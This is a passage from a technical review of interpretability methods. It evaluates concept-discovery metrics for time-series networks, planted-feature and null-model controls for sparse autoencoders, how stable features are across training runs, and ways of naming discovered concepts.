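Planted patterns are only a proxy for what a network uses, because even a perfectly accurate network may not use all of them. If a discovery method gives a planted pattern a low score, the method may be wrong or the network may ignore the pattern. Before running concept discovery, researchers could test whether the network uses the pattern by deleting, moving or replacing it and checking the predictions.

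### Soft scores without a threshold

*CENDRe* replaces the alignment threshold with a continuous overlap. For a mask $m$ and a planted pattern $g$ (1 where the pattern is present and 0 elsewhere), the overlap is the share of the mask's weight that lies inside the pattern:

$$R(m,g)=\frac{\sum_t m_t\,g_t}{\sum_t m_t}.$$

A tiny constant in the denominator makes the overlap of an empty mask zero. Averaging the overlap of concept $k$ with pattern $p$ over all recordings gives $A_{p,k}$. For one channel and $n$ patterns, the soft scores are

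$$\mathrm{sRC}=\frac1n\sum_p \max_k A_{p,k},\qquad \mathrm{sIC}=\frac{\sum_k I_k\,\max_p A_{p,k}}{\sum_k |I_k|}.$$

Soft representation correctness (sRC) matches each pattern to its best concept, so it penalises missed patterns. Soft importance correctness (sIC) matches each concept to its best pattern and gives more weight to concepts with high importance scores.

A network can learn to detect the absence of a square as easily as its presence, so CENDRe also counts each shape's absence as a pattern. The mask for that pattern covers every step where the shape is missing.

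For example, suppose a recording has four steps, with the shape at steps 2 and 3, and a concept's mask is 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The mask's overlap is 1.5/2, or 0.75, with the shape and 0.25 with its absence. In a second recording without the shape, any nonempty mask has an overlap of 0 with the shape and 1 with its absence. Across the two recordings, the average overlap is 0.375 with the shape and 0.625 with its absence. If this is the only concept, sRC is (0.375 + 0.625)/2, or 0.5, and sIC is 0.625.

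The main comparison used nine datasets of 1,000 recordings, each 400 steps long. The shapes were squares, triangles and half-circles, each lasting 40 steps. In three datasets each class had its own shape, in three only one class had a shape, and in three one class had either of two shapes and the other had none. Three architectures with 11 seeds each gave 33 networks per dataset. These are the means:

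| Method | sRC | sIC |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD-ts | 0.741 | 0.556 |
| CENDRe, k-means | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| CENDRe, silhouette (default) | 0.651 | 0.792 |
| CENDRe, HDBSCAN | 0.633 | 0.858 |
| MultiVISION | 0.525 | 0.722 |

ECLAD-ts, MultiVISION and the k-means version of CENDRe need a preset number of concepts. For these, the table uses the number from 2 to 10 that gave the highest sRC. An analyst couldn't choose the number this way for real recordings, which have no planted patterns to compare with. The default version of CENDRe determines the number automatically. Using k-means in CENDRe with the same tuning closes more than half of its sRC gap to ECLAD-ts. Choosing the number by sRC may have hurt the tuned methods on sIC, though.

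*CENDRe* suggests that its default version has a lower sRC partly because its masks mark only the part of a shape that the network uses, such as the corners of a square. This explanation conflicts with the metric, which gives a mask confined to the corners a perfect overlap because the mask lies entirely inside the square. Some of the weight in CENDRe's masks must therefore lie outside the planted shapes, or its concepts must be absent from some recordings.

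### What a mask with no information would score

Scoring a mask that has the same value at every step is a useful check on the metric, because such a mask contains no information about where the shape is. *CENDRe* does not report this baseline but gives the formulas needed to calculate it.

When only one class has a shape, the shape fills 40 of 400 steps in half the recordings. An even mask's overlap with the shape is 0.1 in those recordings and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.05. Its overlap with the absence of the shape is 0.9 in the recordings with the shape and 1 in the others, for an average of 0.95. The sRC is therefore (0.05 + 0.95)/2, or 0.5, and the sIC is 0.95.

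The published formula also penalizes correct masks. A mask of the shape should be empty in recordings without the shape, but the formula counts each empty mask as a zero. Even with one perfect concept for the shape and another for the background, the highest possible sRC is 0.75. Yet ECLAD-ts has a mean of 0.81 to 0.84 on these three datasets, so the published scores must use a different average. Each average may include only recordings that contain the pattern. The next table shows both versions, assuming that all concepts are equally important.

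| Concepts found | sRC / sIC as printed | sRC / sIC with the other average |
|---|---|---|
| One even mask | 0.50 / 0.95 | 0.525 / 0.95 |
| The exact shape only | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 1.00 |
| The exact shape and the exact background | 0.75 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

An uninformative mask scores at least as high on sRC as a perfect mask of the shape alone, whichever average is right, so the useful part of the scale starts at about 0.5. ECLAD-ts is 0.24 above this level, CENDRe 0.15 and MultiVISION 0.03. On the three datasets where each class has its own shape, MultiVISION scores about 0.45, which is worse than an uninformative mask. The evidence that ECLAD-ts locates these shapes better than MultiVISION still holds after this check.

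CENDRe's advantage in sIC means little. An even mask would score at least 0.95 on all nine datasets, while the highest mean for any method on any dataset is 0.884. A method scores high mostly by assigning importance to concepts that cover the background, because the absence of a shape takes up nearly the whole recording. A method that correctly found the background shortcut would deserve a high score, but a method whose masks covered everything would also get one.

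The sIC comparison may also be unfair to ECLAD-ts, whose importance scores range from −1 to 1, while the class-independent scores that CENDRe uses are never negative. The formula takes absolute values only in the denominator, so negative scores can cancel positive ones in the numerator. If two ECLAD-ts concepts each have an overlap of 0.9 and their scores are 1 and −0.5, sIC is (0.9 − 0.45)/1.5, or 0.3. With absolute values in the numerator as well, it would be 0.9. *CENDRe* doesn't explain how negative scores were handled. If this cancellation happened, it would help explain why ECLAD-ts had both the lowest mean and the largest variation.

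The same problem affects the frequency tests, where the planted patterns are narrow frequency bands. CENDRe's default version had a mean sRC of 0.510, almost exactly what an even mask would get. This doesn't prove that its frequency masks are uninformative, because the formula as printed also gives 0.5 to two perfect masks, one for each class's band, if no concept covers the remaining frequencies. The published examples, which have sharp peaks inside the planted bands, are better evidence than the average score.

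Reporting presence and absence separately would make these tests much easier to interpret. An even mask would then score only 0.05 or 0.1 on a planted shape, depending on the average.

### Planting features among the activations

Researchers can also build artificial activations from known directions instead of taking them from a network, as Choi and colleagues did. This removes any doubt about what a network learned.

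In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

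They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real data. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is worrying for medical signals, because a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well could still miss a rare kind of heartbeat.

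The features in this experiment occurred independently of one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. They too found that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. Autoencoders that used matching pursuit, a more flexible way of choosing the active features, reconstructed the data better by exploiting noise from overlapping directions, without learning the true features.

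The benchmark can also test other metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the scores in SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders on language models, partly by checking whether they agree with the recovery of planted features. Two scores failed several of the audit's checks at their usual settings, and Chanin advises against using either score. The audit measures recovery by pairing learned directions with true ones and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. This is stricter than the measure used by Korznikov and colleagues, which lets one learned direction match several true ones.

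### Null models

Researchers can plant a known pattern to test whether a method finds it, and use a null model to test whether the method would produce equally good results with nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested.

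The paper gives a similar example from a language model with random weights, where some activations correlated weakly with whether film reviews were positive or negative. Correcting for multiple tests removes such correlations, but it doesn't remove effects that are well above chance and also appear in a random network. The paper therefore recommends comparing the trained network with randomised versions.

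Different controls remove different explanations for a result:

| Control | What the analyst changes | What a result that survives may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Random segments | Replace the concept's stretches with random ones of the same number and length | Any stretches of that size matter as much |
| Shuffled labels | Train the same architecture after assigning the class labels at random | Structure in the recordings that does not depend on the class |
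| Untrained network | Keep the architecture but use random weights | The recordings and the architecture |
| Random dictionary | Keep the trained network but fix the dictionary's directions at random | The flexibility of the remaining parts of the method |

A network trained on shuffled labels can fit them only by memorising recordings, so its validation accuracy stays near chance. Early stopping would end training almost immediately, leaving something close to an untrained network. For a better comparison, the analyst can train the network until its training accuracy is similar to that of the original network.

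If $b$ of $N$ null runs score at least as high as the real analysis, a standard estimate of the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+N}.$$

With 19 null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. An analyst with ten concepts can compare the highest score in the real analysis with the highest in each null run, which accounts for having looked at all ten. The comparison has to use scores before normalisation, because the normalisation in ECLAD-ts and CENDRe would give the top concept a score of about 1 or −1 even in a null run.

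*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder controls, such as randomising one block of a network or using a partly trained version. These can show where in the network or when in training a result first appears.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the untrained-network control to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and on several randomised versions. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which marked words activated the feature.

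The descriptions worked about as well for many of the random models as for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. In another control, each word got a new random input vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. The method therefore needs some consistent structure in the input, but that structure doesn't have to come from training.

One reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE ...* argues that the description test is too easy because many features of a random network respond to a single word, and "activates on this word" is a simple description to write and check. The reply also quotes a 2023 control by the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers studied a small model with random weights and could not find interpretations that made much sense, except for single-word features.

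The paper's own measurements support this reply. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random models the features stayed tied to one or a few words. Their result shows that a high average description score is not enough to prove that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models, and that a simple additional measure can reveal a difference between trained and random models. They don't claim that the autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

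Korznikov and colleagues used random dictionaries instead of random networks. They trained autoencoders on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, restricting one part of each. One version kept the dictionary's directions fixed at random values. Another let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. A third fixed the encoder's weights, which determine what activates each feature.

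The main comparison is between fully trained autoencoders and the best restricted version on each test. The fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for descriptions, versus 0.87 for the restricted version. They scored 0.72 versus 0.69 for detecting a known concept from a single feature, and 0.72 versus 0.73 for changing one fact without changing others.

No single restricted version did this well on every task. In the main setting, the version with fixed directions scored 0.69 on detecting concepts but only 0.55 on changing facts. The version with limited movement scored 0.73 on changing facts but only 0.66 on detecting concepts. Across all models and layers, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for changing facts. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining results are weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

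The version with limited movement is also less random than it sounds. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Training can therefore turn each direction a long way towards a useful feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature would almost never have a similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting point, but that doesn't rule out partial learning.

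The fixed directions are a cleaner control, and they still detect concepts uncomfortably well. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current tests, not as proof that sparse autoencoders fail. They suggest that new methods should clearly beat these baselines, which is reasonable for time series as well.

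### Null controls for time series

Neither Holzapfel and colleagues nor *CENDRe* reports a null control for concept discovery. An untrained network would be an especially informative control for convolutional models, because random filters still turn different shapes into different activations. Clustering the activations of an untrained heartbeat network might well separate the main spike from the flat stretches. If so, a neat mask over the spike would be weak evidence of what the trained network had learned. The same concern applies to the planted squares, and running ECLAD-ts on untrained networks would show how much of its representation score depends on training.

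Some other studies of sequential data included related controls. Meng and colleagues used random stretches, Yeo and colleagues used random directions and a random removal order, Madsen and colleagues used random concepts, and Mincu and colleagues shuffled the concept labels. These controls test whether a chosen stretch, direction or ranking is better than a random one, but not whether the same concepts would appear in a network that had learned nothing.

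## Checking that the same concepts come back

A concept can pass every null control and still be missing when the analyst repeats the analysis. What a missing concept means depends on what changed between the runs.

| What changes | What stays the same | What it may mean if the concepts change |
|---|---|---|
| The network's training seed | Architecture and training data | Equally accurate networks learned different things, so the concepts describe one network and not the task |
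| The discovery method's seed | The network and the recordings | Several sets of concepts fit the activations about equally well, or the algorithm stopped at a poor solution |
| The data sample | The network and the discovery seed | A concept depends on a few recordings, or is too rare for a sample of this size |
| The layer or number of concepts | The network and the recordings | A concept exists only at one level of detail, such as a wide spike that splits in two when the analyst asks for more concepts |

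If several of these change at once, the analyst can't tell which one caused the difference. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied networks that solve physical equations over space and time. They trained three networks per equation and three sparse autoencoders on each network. The same design for the heartbeat network would give nine runs, which form nine pairs on the same network and 27 pairs on different networks. If the pairs on the same network agree and the pairs on different networks don't, the networks differ and the discovery method is probably fine.

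### Matching two runs

Concepts come out in an arbitrary order, so the analyst first has to work out which concept in one run corresponds to which in the other. The usual way is to calculate the cosine similarity between every concept in run A and every concept in run B:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| A3 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

If each concept in A simply takes its most similar concept in B, then A2 and A3 both take B2, and B3 is left over. One-to-one assignment prevents this by choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest average:

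$$S(A,B)=\max_{\pi}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

Pairing the concepts in the order listed gives an average of (0.92 + 0.60 + 0.20)/3, or 0.57. Pairing A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 instead raises the average to (0.92 + 0.58 + 0.55)/3, or 0.68, the highest possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every order.

Many studies count a concept as recovered if its cosine is at least 0.7, and only one of the three pairs here passes. The average of 0.68 looks better because it combines one excellent match with two mediocre ones, so both the average and the fraction recovered are worth reporting. In the second row, A2 is about equally similar to B2 and B3, so run B may have split a pattern that run A merged.

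A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a loose match in two or three dimensions but a close one in a thousand. It is weak evidence of a match when concepts have no negative entries, as with NMF. Two lists of 32 random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, so most random pairs in the heartbeat network would pass. The analyst should therefore compare the result with scores from random dictionaries of the same kind. Those scores should come from the same matching procedure, because picking the best partner out of many raises the score even for random directions.

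Concept directions can only be compared by cosine similarity within one layer of one network. The fifth filter of one heartbeat network does not correspond to the fifth filter of another. After retraining the network, the analyst therefore has to compare where and when the concepts are active on the same recordings. Shuffling time steps is a poor baseline for this comparison. Patil and colleagues found that every smooth concept passes such a test easily, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that any two slowly varying curves share.

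### How many features two seeds share

Most of the evidence on how the discovery method's random seed affects the concepts it finds comes from sparse autoencoders on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if it was matched to the same feature in the other autoencoder by both encoder weights and decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

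Only 42% of the features were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% were shared. As more autoencoders were trained, the share of features with a match grew slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

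The type of autoencoder matters too, but studies disagree on which is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with an L1 penalty than with TopK. *Position*, which argues that every study should report consistency between runs, found the opposite on synthetic activations. TopK recovered the planted directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for L1, and agreement between runs followed a similar pattern.

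*Position* bases its case for TopK on a theorem. If every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ directions, and different sums never coincide, then enough suitable examples determine the dictionary up to order and scale. The number of examples in the proof is

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2,$$

where $n$ is the size of the dictionary. For the 16 features in the synthetic test, with three active at a time, this is 940,800, and for a real dictionary it is astronomically large. (The test itself managed with 50,000.) The theorem explains why sparsity can make a dictionary unique, but it can't guarantee that a particular autoencoder has found it. The synthetic test was also easy, because TopK received the correct number of active features. On real language-model activations *Position* reports an average matched cosine of about 0.80 for TopK, which isn't directly comparable with a 42% share above a threshold.

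### What the unstable features do

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights. On average, a feature had a similar one in about 75% of the other 95 autoencoders. Some features were much more stable than others: 52% returned in at least 95% of the runs, while 10% returned in at most 5%.

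These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because the criterion is easier to meet. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, on a different model and with a dictionary half the size. They also let several features match the same partner, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same results.

They then removed random sets of features from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token prediction far more. Most unstable features responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

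This is reassuring for anyone who wants to summarize what a network mostly does. But the damage is an average over all the text, so removing a feature for a rare but important pattern would look just as harmless.

As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. An L1 autoencoder with similar sparsity had only 0.3% unstable features, but it explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

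Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the untrained-network control from the previous section. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, even though automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. Measuring stability therefore revealed a failure that the description scores did not.

### Rotation within a subspace

A feature can disappear even when the next run has found the same part of the activation space. Similarly, if a camera tripod has three legs at right angles to one another and someone turns it by 60 degrees about its upright axis, each leg, seen from above, ends up midway between two of the old positions. Any point in the room can still be reached by moving along the directions of the three legs, forwards or backwards, but none of the legs is where a leg used to be.

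The cosines between the new legs and the old ones are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.67&0.67&-0.33\\-0.33&0.67&0.67\\0.67&-0.33&0.67\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both sets of legs span the same space, but the best assignment averages 0.67 and no pair reaches 0.7, so by the usual criterion no concept has come back. In the heartbeat network, one run might return separate features for the height, width and steepness of a spike, while another returns three mixtures of them. A reader could easily think the two lists describe different networks.

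Sparsity is supposed to prevent this rotation. If each recording varied in only one of the three properties, describing it would take one nonzero entry with the original directions but several with the rotated ones, so training would favour the original directions. Rotation is likely when the properties usually vary together and no set of directions gives a clearly sparser description than the others.

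An analyst can check for rotation by measuring what share of the squared length of a direction from one run lies in the subspace spanned by the other run's directions. For the tripod, this share is 100%. Gerasimov and colleagues did a similar check on the unstable features of each dictionary and found that the main directions of these features in one run accurately described the unstable features of other runs.

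The subspace is large, though, with an effective dimension 59% to 65% of the layer's, compared with about 80% for the stable features. A random subspace with 60% of the layer's dimensions would contain 60% of a random direction's squared length on average, so some of the overlap was inevitable.

In a cleaner, synthetic experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 came back only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 came back in nearly every run. Rotation is therefore enough to make features unstable, though they accept that it may not explain every unstable feature in real models.

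### Changing the amount of data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The table shows their results for a BatchTopK autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
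|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

By 25 million tokens, the reconstruction was already very close to the reference. An analyst who watched only the reconstruction error would have stopped long before the features settled.

The first column measures a weak form of agreement. In one pair with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the first feature's description was about medical topics and its partner's was about mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a cosine above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

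Even the second column may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs, both features have the same index in their dictionaries. This would hardly ever happen by chance among thousands of features, so the runs probably started from the same initial weights. Sharing initial weights is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the data, but it also makes features easier to match. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about an earlier study that matched features across layers of Gemma 2, because its autoencoders all started from the same seed.

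### Stable dictionaries and their costs

One remedy is to tie the dictionary to the data. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder a direction can point anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Using every activation would be too slow, so they first reduce the dataset to 32,000 k-means centroids $C$. The dictionary is then

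$$D = WC+\Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ holds the weights of one average and $\Lambda$ is a small correction of limited size. Without the correction, the dictionary reconstructs the activations less well, because the centroids miss the most extreme ones.

They trained each method four times on the image model DINOv2 and measured stability as the average matched cosine.

| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
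|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| L1 autoencoder | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Archetypal autoencoder with correction | 0.93 | 89.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |

(The last two are variants of NMF that accept negative activations.) The archetypal version appears to gain stability with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. On collages of four objects, its best concept for each object detected that object with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

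Some of the stability may come from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, $W$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zeros, so every run that uses the same centroids starts with the same dictionary. Changing the seed therefore changes much less than it would in an ordinary autoencoder. Recomputing the centroids with a new seed for each run would be a stricter test.

The other drawbacks are an extra clustering step over the whole dataset and a dictionary whose directions are closer together. The most similar pair had a cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK, so the analyst may have to merge near-duplicates. A rare pattern could also be lost if no centroid represents it.

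*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) uses weight regularisation, a simpler method that adds the squared encoder and decoder weights, multiplied by a small constant, to the training loss. With TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live features common to training runs with different seeds from under 2% to about 35%.

However, the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features. In the configuration they examined most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than their percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not compare their method with an ordinary autoencoder of that size. Anyone short of time could try such an autoencoder first.

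As a third remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues suggest pooling the features of several autoencoders, removing duplicates, keeping the features that recur most often and briefly retraining the result. This preserved the explained variance, but the analyst has to train several autoencoders to get one, and the method discards unstable features instead of explaining them.

For the heartbeat network, NMF is again a reasonable first choice. The NMF variants were very stable in Fel and colleagues' comparison, and their poor reconstruction matters less in a layer with 32 filters than in a large image model.

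### Stability on sequences

There is much less evidence for time series. *CENDRe* includes a sensitivity analysis on four synthetic datasets with 11 seeds each. It varies the number of small clusters in the first stage from 11 to 3,200 and measures how much of the variance in the scores this number and the seed each explain. For representation correctness, which measures how well masks match planted patterns, the seed explained 0.70 of the variance on average and the number of clusters only 0.02. For importance correctness, the shares were 0.58 and 0.07.

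The seed therefore matters far more than the setting. But the same seed controlled both network training and concept extraction, so the experiment can't show whether the networks learned different things or the clustering was unstable. The 0.70 is a share of variance, so it doesn't show how much the scores varied overall. Even when scores are stable, the concepts may differ between runs, because two runs can match the planted patterns equally well with different masks.

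Yeo and colleagues measured how stable the concepts themselves were. They retrained all of TI-SAE, both dictionary and selector, with three seeds on the same frozen clinical network, and matched the concepts across runs by their weights on the clinical variables.

| Comparison of matched concepts | Result | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between variable weights | 0.724 | 0.034 |
| Pairs sharing at least two of their three main variables | 77% | 1.2% |
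| Similarity of activity over time | 0.724 | 0.382 |
| Correlation of total activity across patients | 0.408 | 0.093 |

The baseline drew partners at random instead of choosing the best ones, so it is lower than a matched baseline would be. Still, 77% is far too high to be chance, so the same groups of variables do come back.

It is less clear that the concepts come back because of what the network learned. The cosine of 0.724 compares lists of clinical variables. Unlike directions in the activations, these lists can be compared across networks. When Yeo and colleagues matched the dictionary with dictionaries from four other networks, the cosines were 0.71 to 0.80 and the variable overlap was 77.5% to 88.2%. Concepts from a different network matched about as well as concepts from a rerun on the same one. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the groupings come largely from the data. The penalty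 for mixing organ systems presumably contributes too.

The correlation across patients depends more on the network. It was 0.41 for reruns on the same network but only 0.11 to 0.25 between networks. Even 0.41 is modest, so two concepts with nearly the same variables can be active in different patients. If a clinician is told that "acute kidney injury" was active in a patient, another run might not have activated the matching concept for that patient.

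Yeo and colleagues also retrained the two stages separately. With the dictionary fixed, selectors trained from different seeds ranked the concepts similarly (a rank correlation of 0.87) and shared about 53 of the top 64 concepts for each patient. When the dictionary changed too, the top 64 of one run were much harder to recover from the ranking of another. Most of the variation in importance rankings therefore seems to come from the dictionary.

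### When an unstable concept is still true

An unstable concept can still be a correct description. Rotating a set of directions gives a different set that describes the same activations. A run may also have room for only some of the patterns that a network represents. Paulo and Belrose found features that appeared in only one dictionary but had clear descriptions and good scores, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be taken as the complete list of features a model uses.

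A good description isn't enough reason to trust an unstable feature, as we saw with the random networks. Ablating the feature and comparing the effect with a matched control gives better evidence, because it can show that the network depends on something in that direction, whether or not another run would find the same feature.

Concepts can be stable without explaining the model well. PCA returns the same components every time on the same data, including the broad ones that mix unrelated patterns. TI-SAE finds the same variable groups even when the network changes, so we learn little about any one network from seeing them again.

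How much stability an analysis needs depends on the claim. One run can be enough to show that removing a particular direction makes the network miss a particular beat. Saying that the network has a concept for wide spikes implies that the concept is a distinct unit, so it should reappear with new discovery seeds and new samples of data. To claim that networks trained on this task learn to detect wide spikes, the concept should also reappear in retrained networks.

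For the heartbeat network with ten concepts, a useful report would state, for each concept, how many other runs on the same network returned it and how many retrained networks had a concept active on the same stretches of the same recordings. It would also give the average cosine between matched concepts, the share of pairs above the threshold, and both figures for random dictionaries. New data samples should leave out whole patients, because beats from one patient resemble each other. If a concept doesn't return, the analyst can check whether its subspace does and, if so, present the group of concepts together. The report should illustrate the run that agrees best with the others on average, not one chosen by eye.

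## Naming concepts and testing them on people

Concept discovery returns only a group of activations or a direction in activation space, so someone has to name it. The name matters a great deal because it is often all that the reader of an explanation sees. People can recognize a patch of zebra skin without a caption, but a stretch of bearing vibration needs one, and even an engineer may not be able to tell from the plot whether the caption is right.

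### Ways to arrive at a name

The simplest way to name a concept is to plot, side by side, the recordings in which it is strongest. For the heartbeat network, an analyst might line up 20 recordings and call the concept "wide spike". But the recordings may share something else, especially if most come from one patient. Plots that show only the masked stretch also hide its context. As Abeywickrama and colleagues point out, the same flat line can be normal in one place and unexpected in another. It helps to show what came before the concept, some weaker examples, and some similar-looking recordings in which the concept is absent.

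Another way to name a concept is to correlate its strength with known signal properties, as Mishra did for the features of Chronos. The name can then only come from the properties the analyst listed. If wide spikes are usually tall and the list includes height but not width, a concept that responds to width will get the label "tall spike". The properties also may not describe the recording itself. ConceptTime summarises a segment partly by its peak frequency, autocorrelation and skewness, but calculates these from the forecast errors divided by the predicted uncertainty. A peak at 5 Hz means the errors repeat five times a second, and the recording may be strongest at another frequency.

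Engineers may prefer to name a concept by its frequency band. In *CENDRe*'s test on one synthetic dataset, the time masks had no readable pattern, but the frequency masks fell into distinct bands. One of the two concepts combined a fairly high band with content near zero frequency, so a name based on one band would be incomplete. Even the right band doesn't identify what caused the signal. The bearings' 2,000 Hz peak, for example, probably came from ringing metal.

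Signal temporal logic, a formal language that engineers use to specify how machines should behave, can turn a description into a rule that a computer can check. "Eventually" (F) requires a condition to hold at some moment in an interval, "globally" (G) requires it to hold throughout, and "until" (U) requires one condition to hold until another becomes true. For example, a wide spike could be a voltage that, starting at some point in the first 600 milliseconds, stays at or above 0.5 millivolts for 100 milliseconds:

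$$F_{[0,600]}\,G_{[0,100]}\,(x\ge 0.5).$$

The robustness of the formula measures by how much a recording meets or misses the rule:

$$\rho=\max_{0\le t\le 600}\;\min_{t\le s\le t+100}\big(x(s)-0.5\big).$$

The robustness is 0.2 if the lowest voltage in the best 100-millisecond stretch is 0.7, and −0.4 for a narrow spike whose best stretch drops to 0.1.

In *Guided by Stars*, Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025) built a classifier on such formulas. They sampled formulas from a grammar, kept those that behaved differently on a fixed set of signals, and trained the classifier to use them. The concepts have exact meanings from the start, but they belong to the new classifier, not to an existing network. To name a discovered concept this way, an analyst would have to search for a formula whose robustness rises and falls with the concept's activation. Even the best match might describe something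 that only occurs alongside the concept.

Simplifying a rule can also change its meaning. A shorter paper by the same team, *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (2025), adjusts the thresholds and polarity of its rules to match the data better. Changing the polarity can turn "above" into "below". The new rule may describe the classifier's reasoning less accurately, even if it describes the recordings better.

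### Labels written by a language model

The quickest way to name a concept is to show a language model its strongest examples and ask for a name. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of features in language models, GPT-4o-mini writes a short explanation of a feature from the texts with the highest activations, then tests the explanation by using it to predict the feature's activations on other texts. This catches explanations that fit only the examples they came from, but Heap and colleagues found that features of untrained networks can also do well on such tests.

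Yeo and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to label TI-SAE's clinical concepts. For each concept selected in more than 1% of patients, the model received the concept's three main variables, its odds ratio for death, and up to 20 examples with their measurements. It returned a name of two to six words and a short description. The prompt also included whether each example patient had died. A concept found mostly in survivors might get a reassuring name because those patients survived, and using that name later to explain a low risk would be circular.

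A similar procedure failed on a standard sparse autoencoder. Its top ten features were active in every patient, and their labels described the same patient as having stable vital signs, a fast heart rate with unstable circulation, and low blood pressure that required drugs. Yeo and colleagues suspect that each label described what the feature's strongest examples had in common rather than what activated it. These features were not tied to particular variables or hours, so the labels could not be proved wrong.

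### Coherence, names and usefulness

Studies with people often merge three questions:

- Do people see that a concept's examples belong together?
- Do they agree on its name?
- Does the concept help them predict what the model will do, or correct it?

People may agree that a group of 20 curves look alike without having a word for them, or they may agree on the name "wide spike" when the network actually responds to the spike's steep onset. In ACE's experiments on images, people recognised the groups almost perfectly but agreed much less on what to call them.

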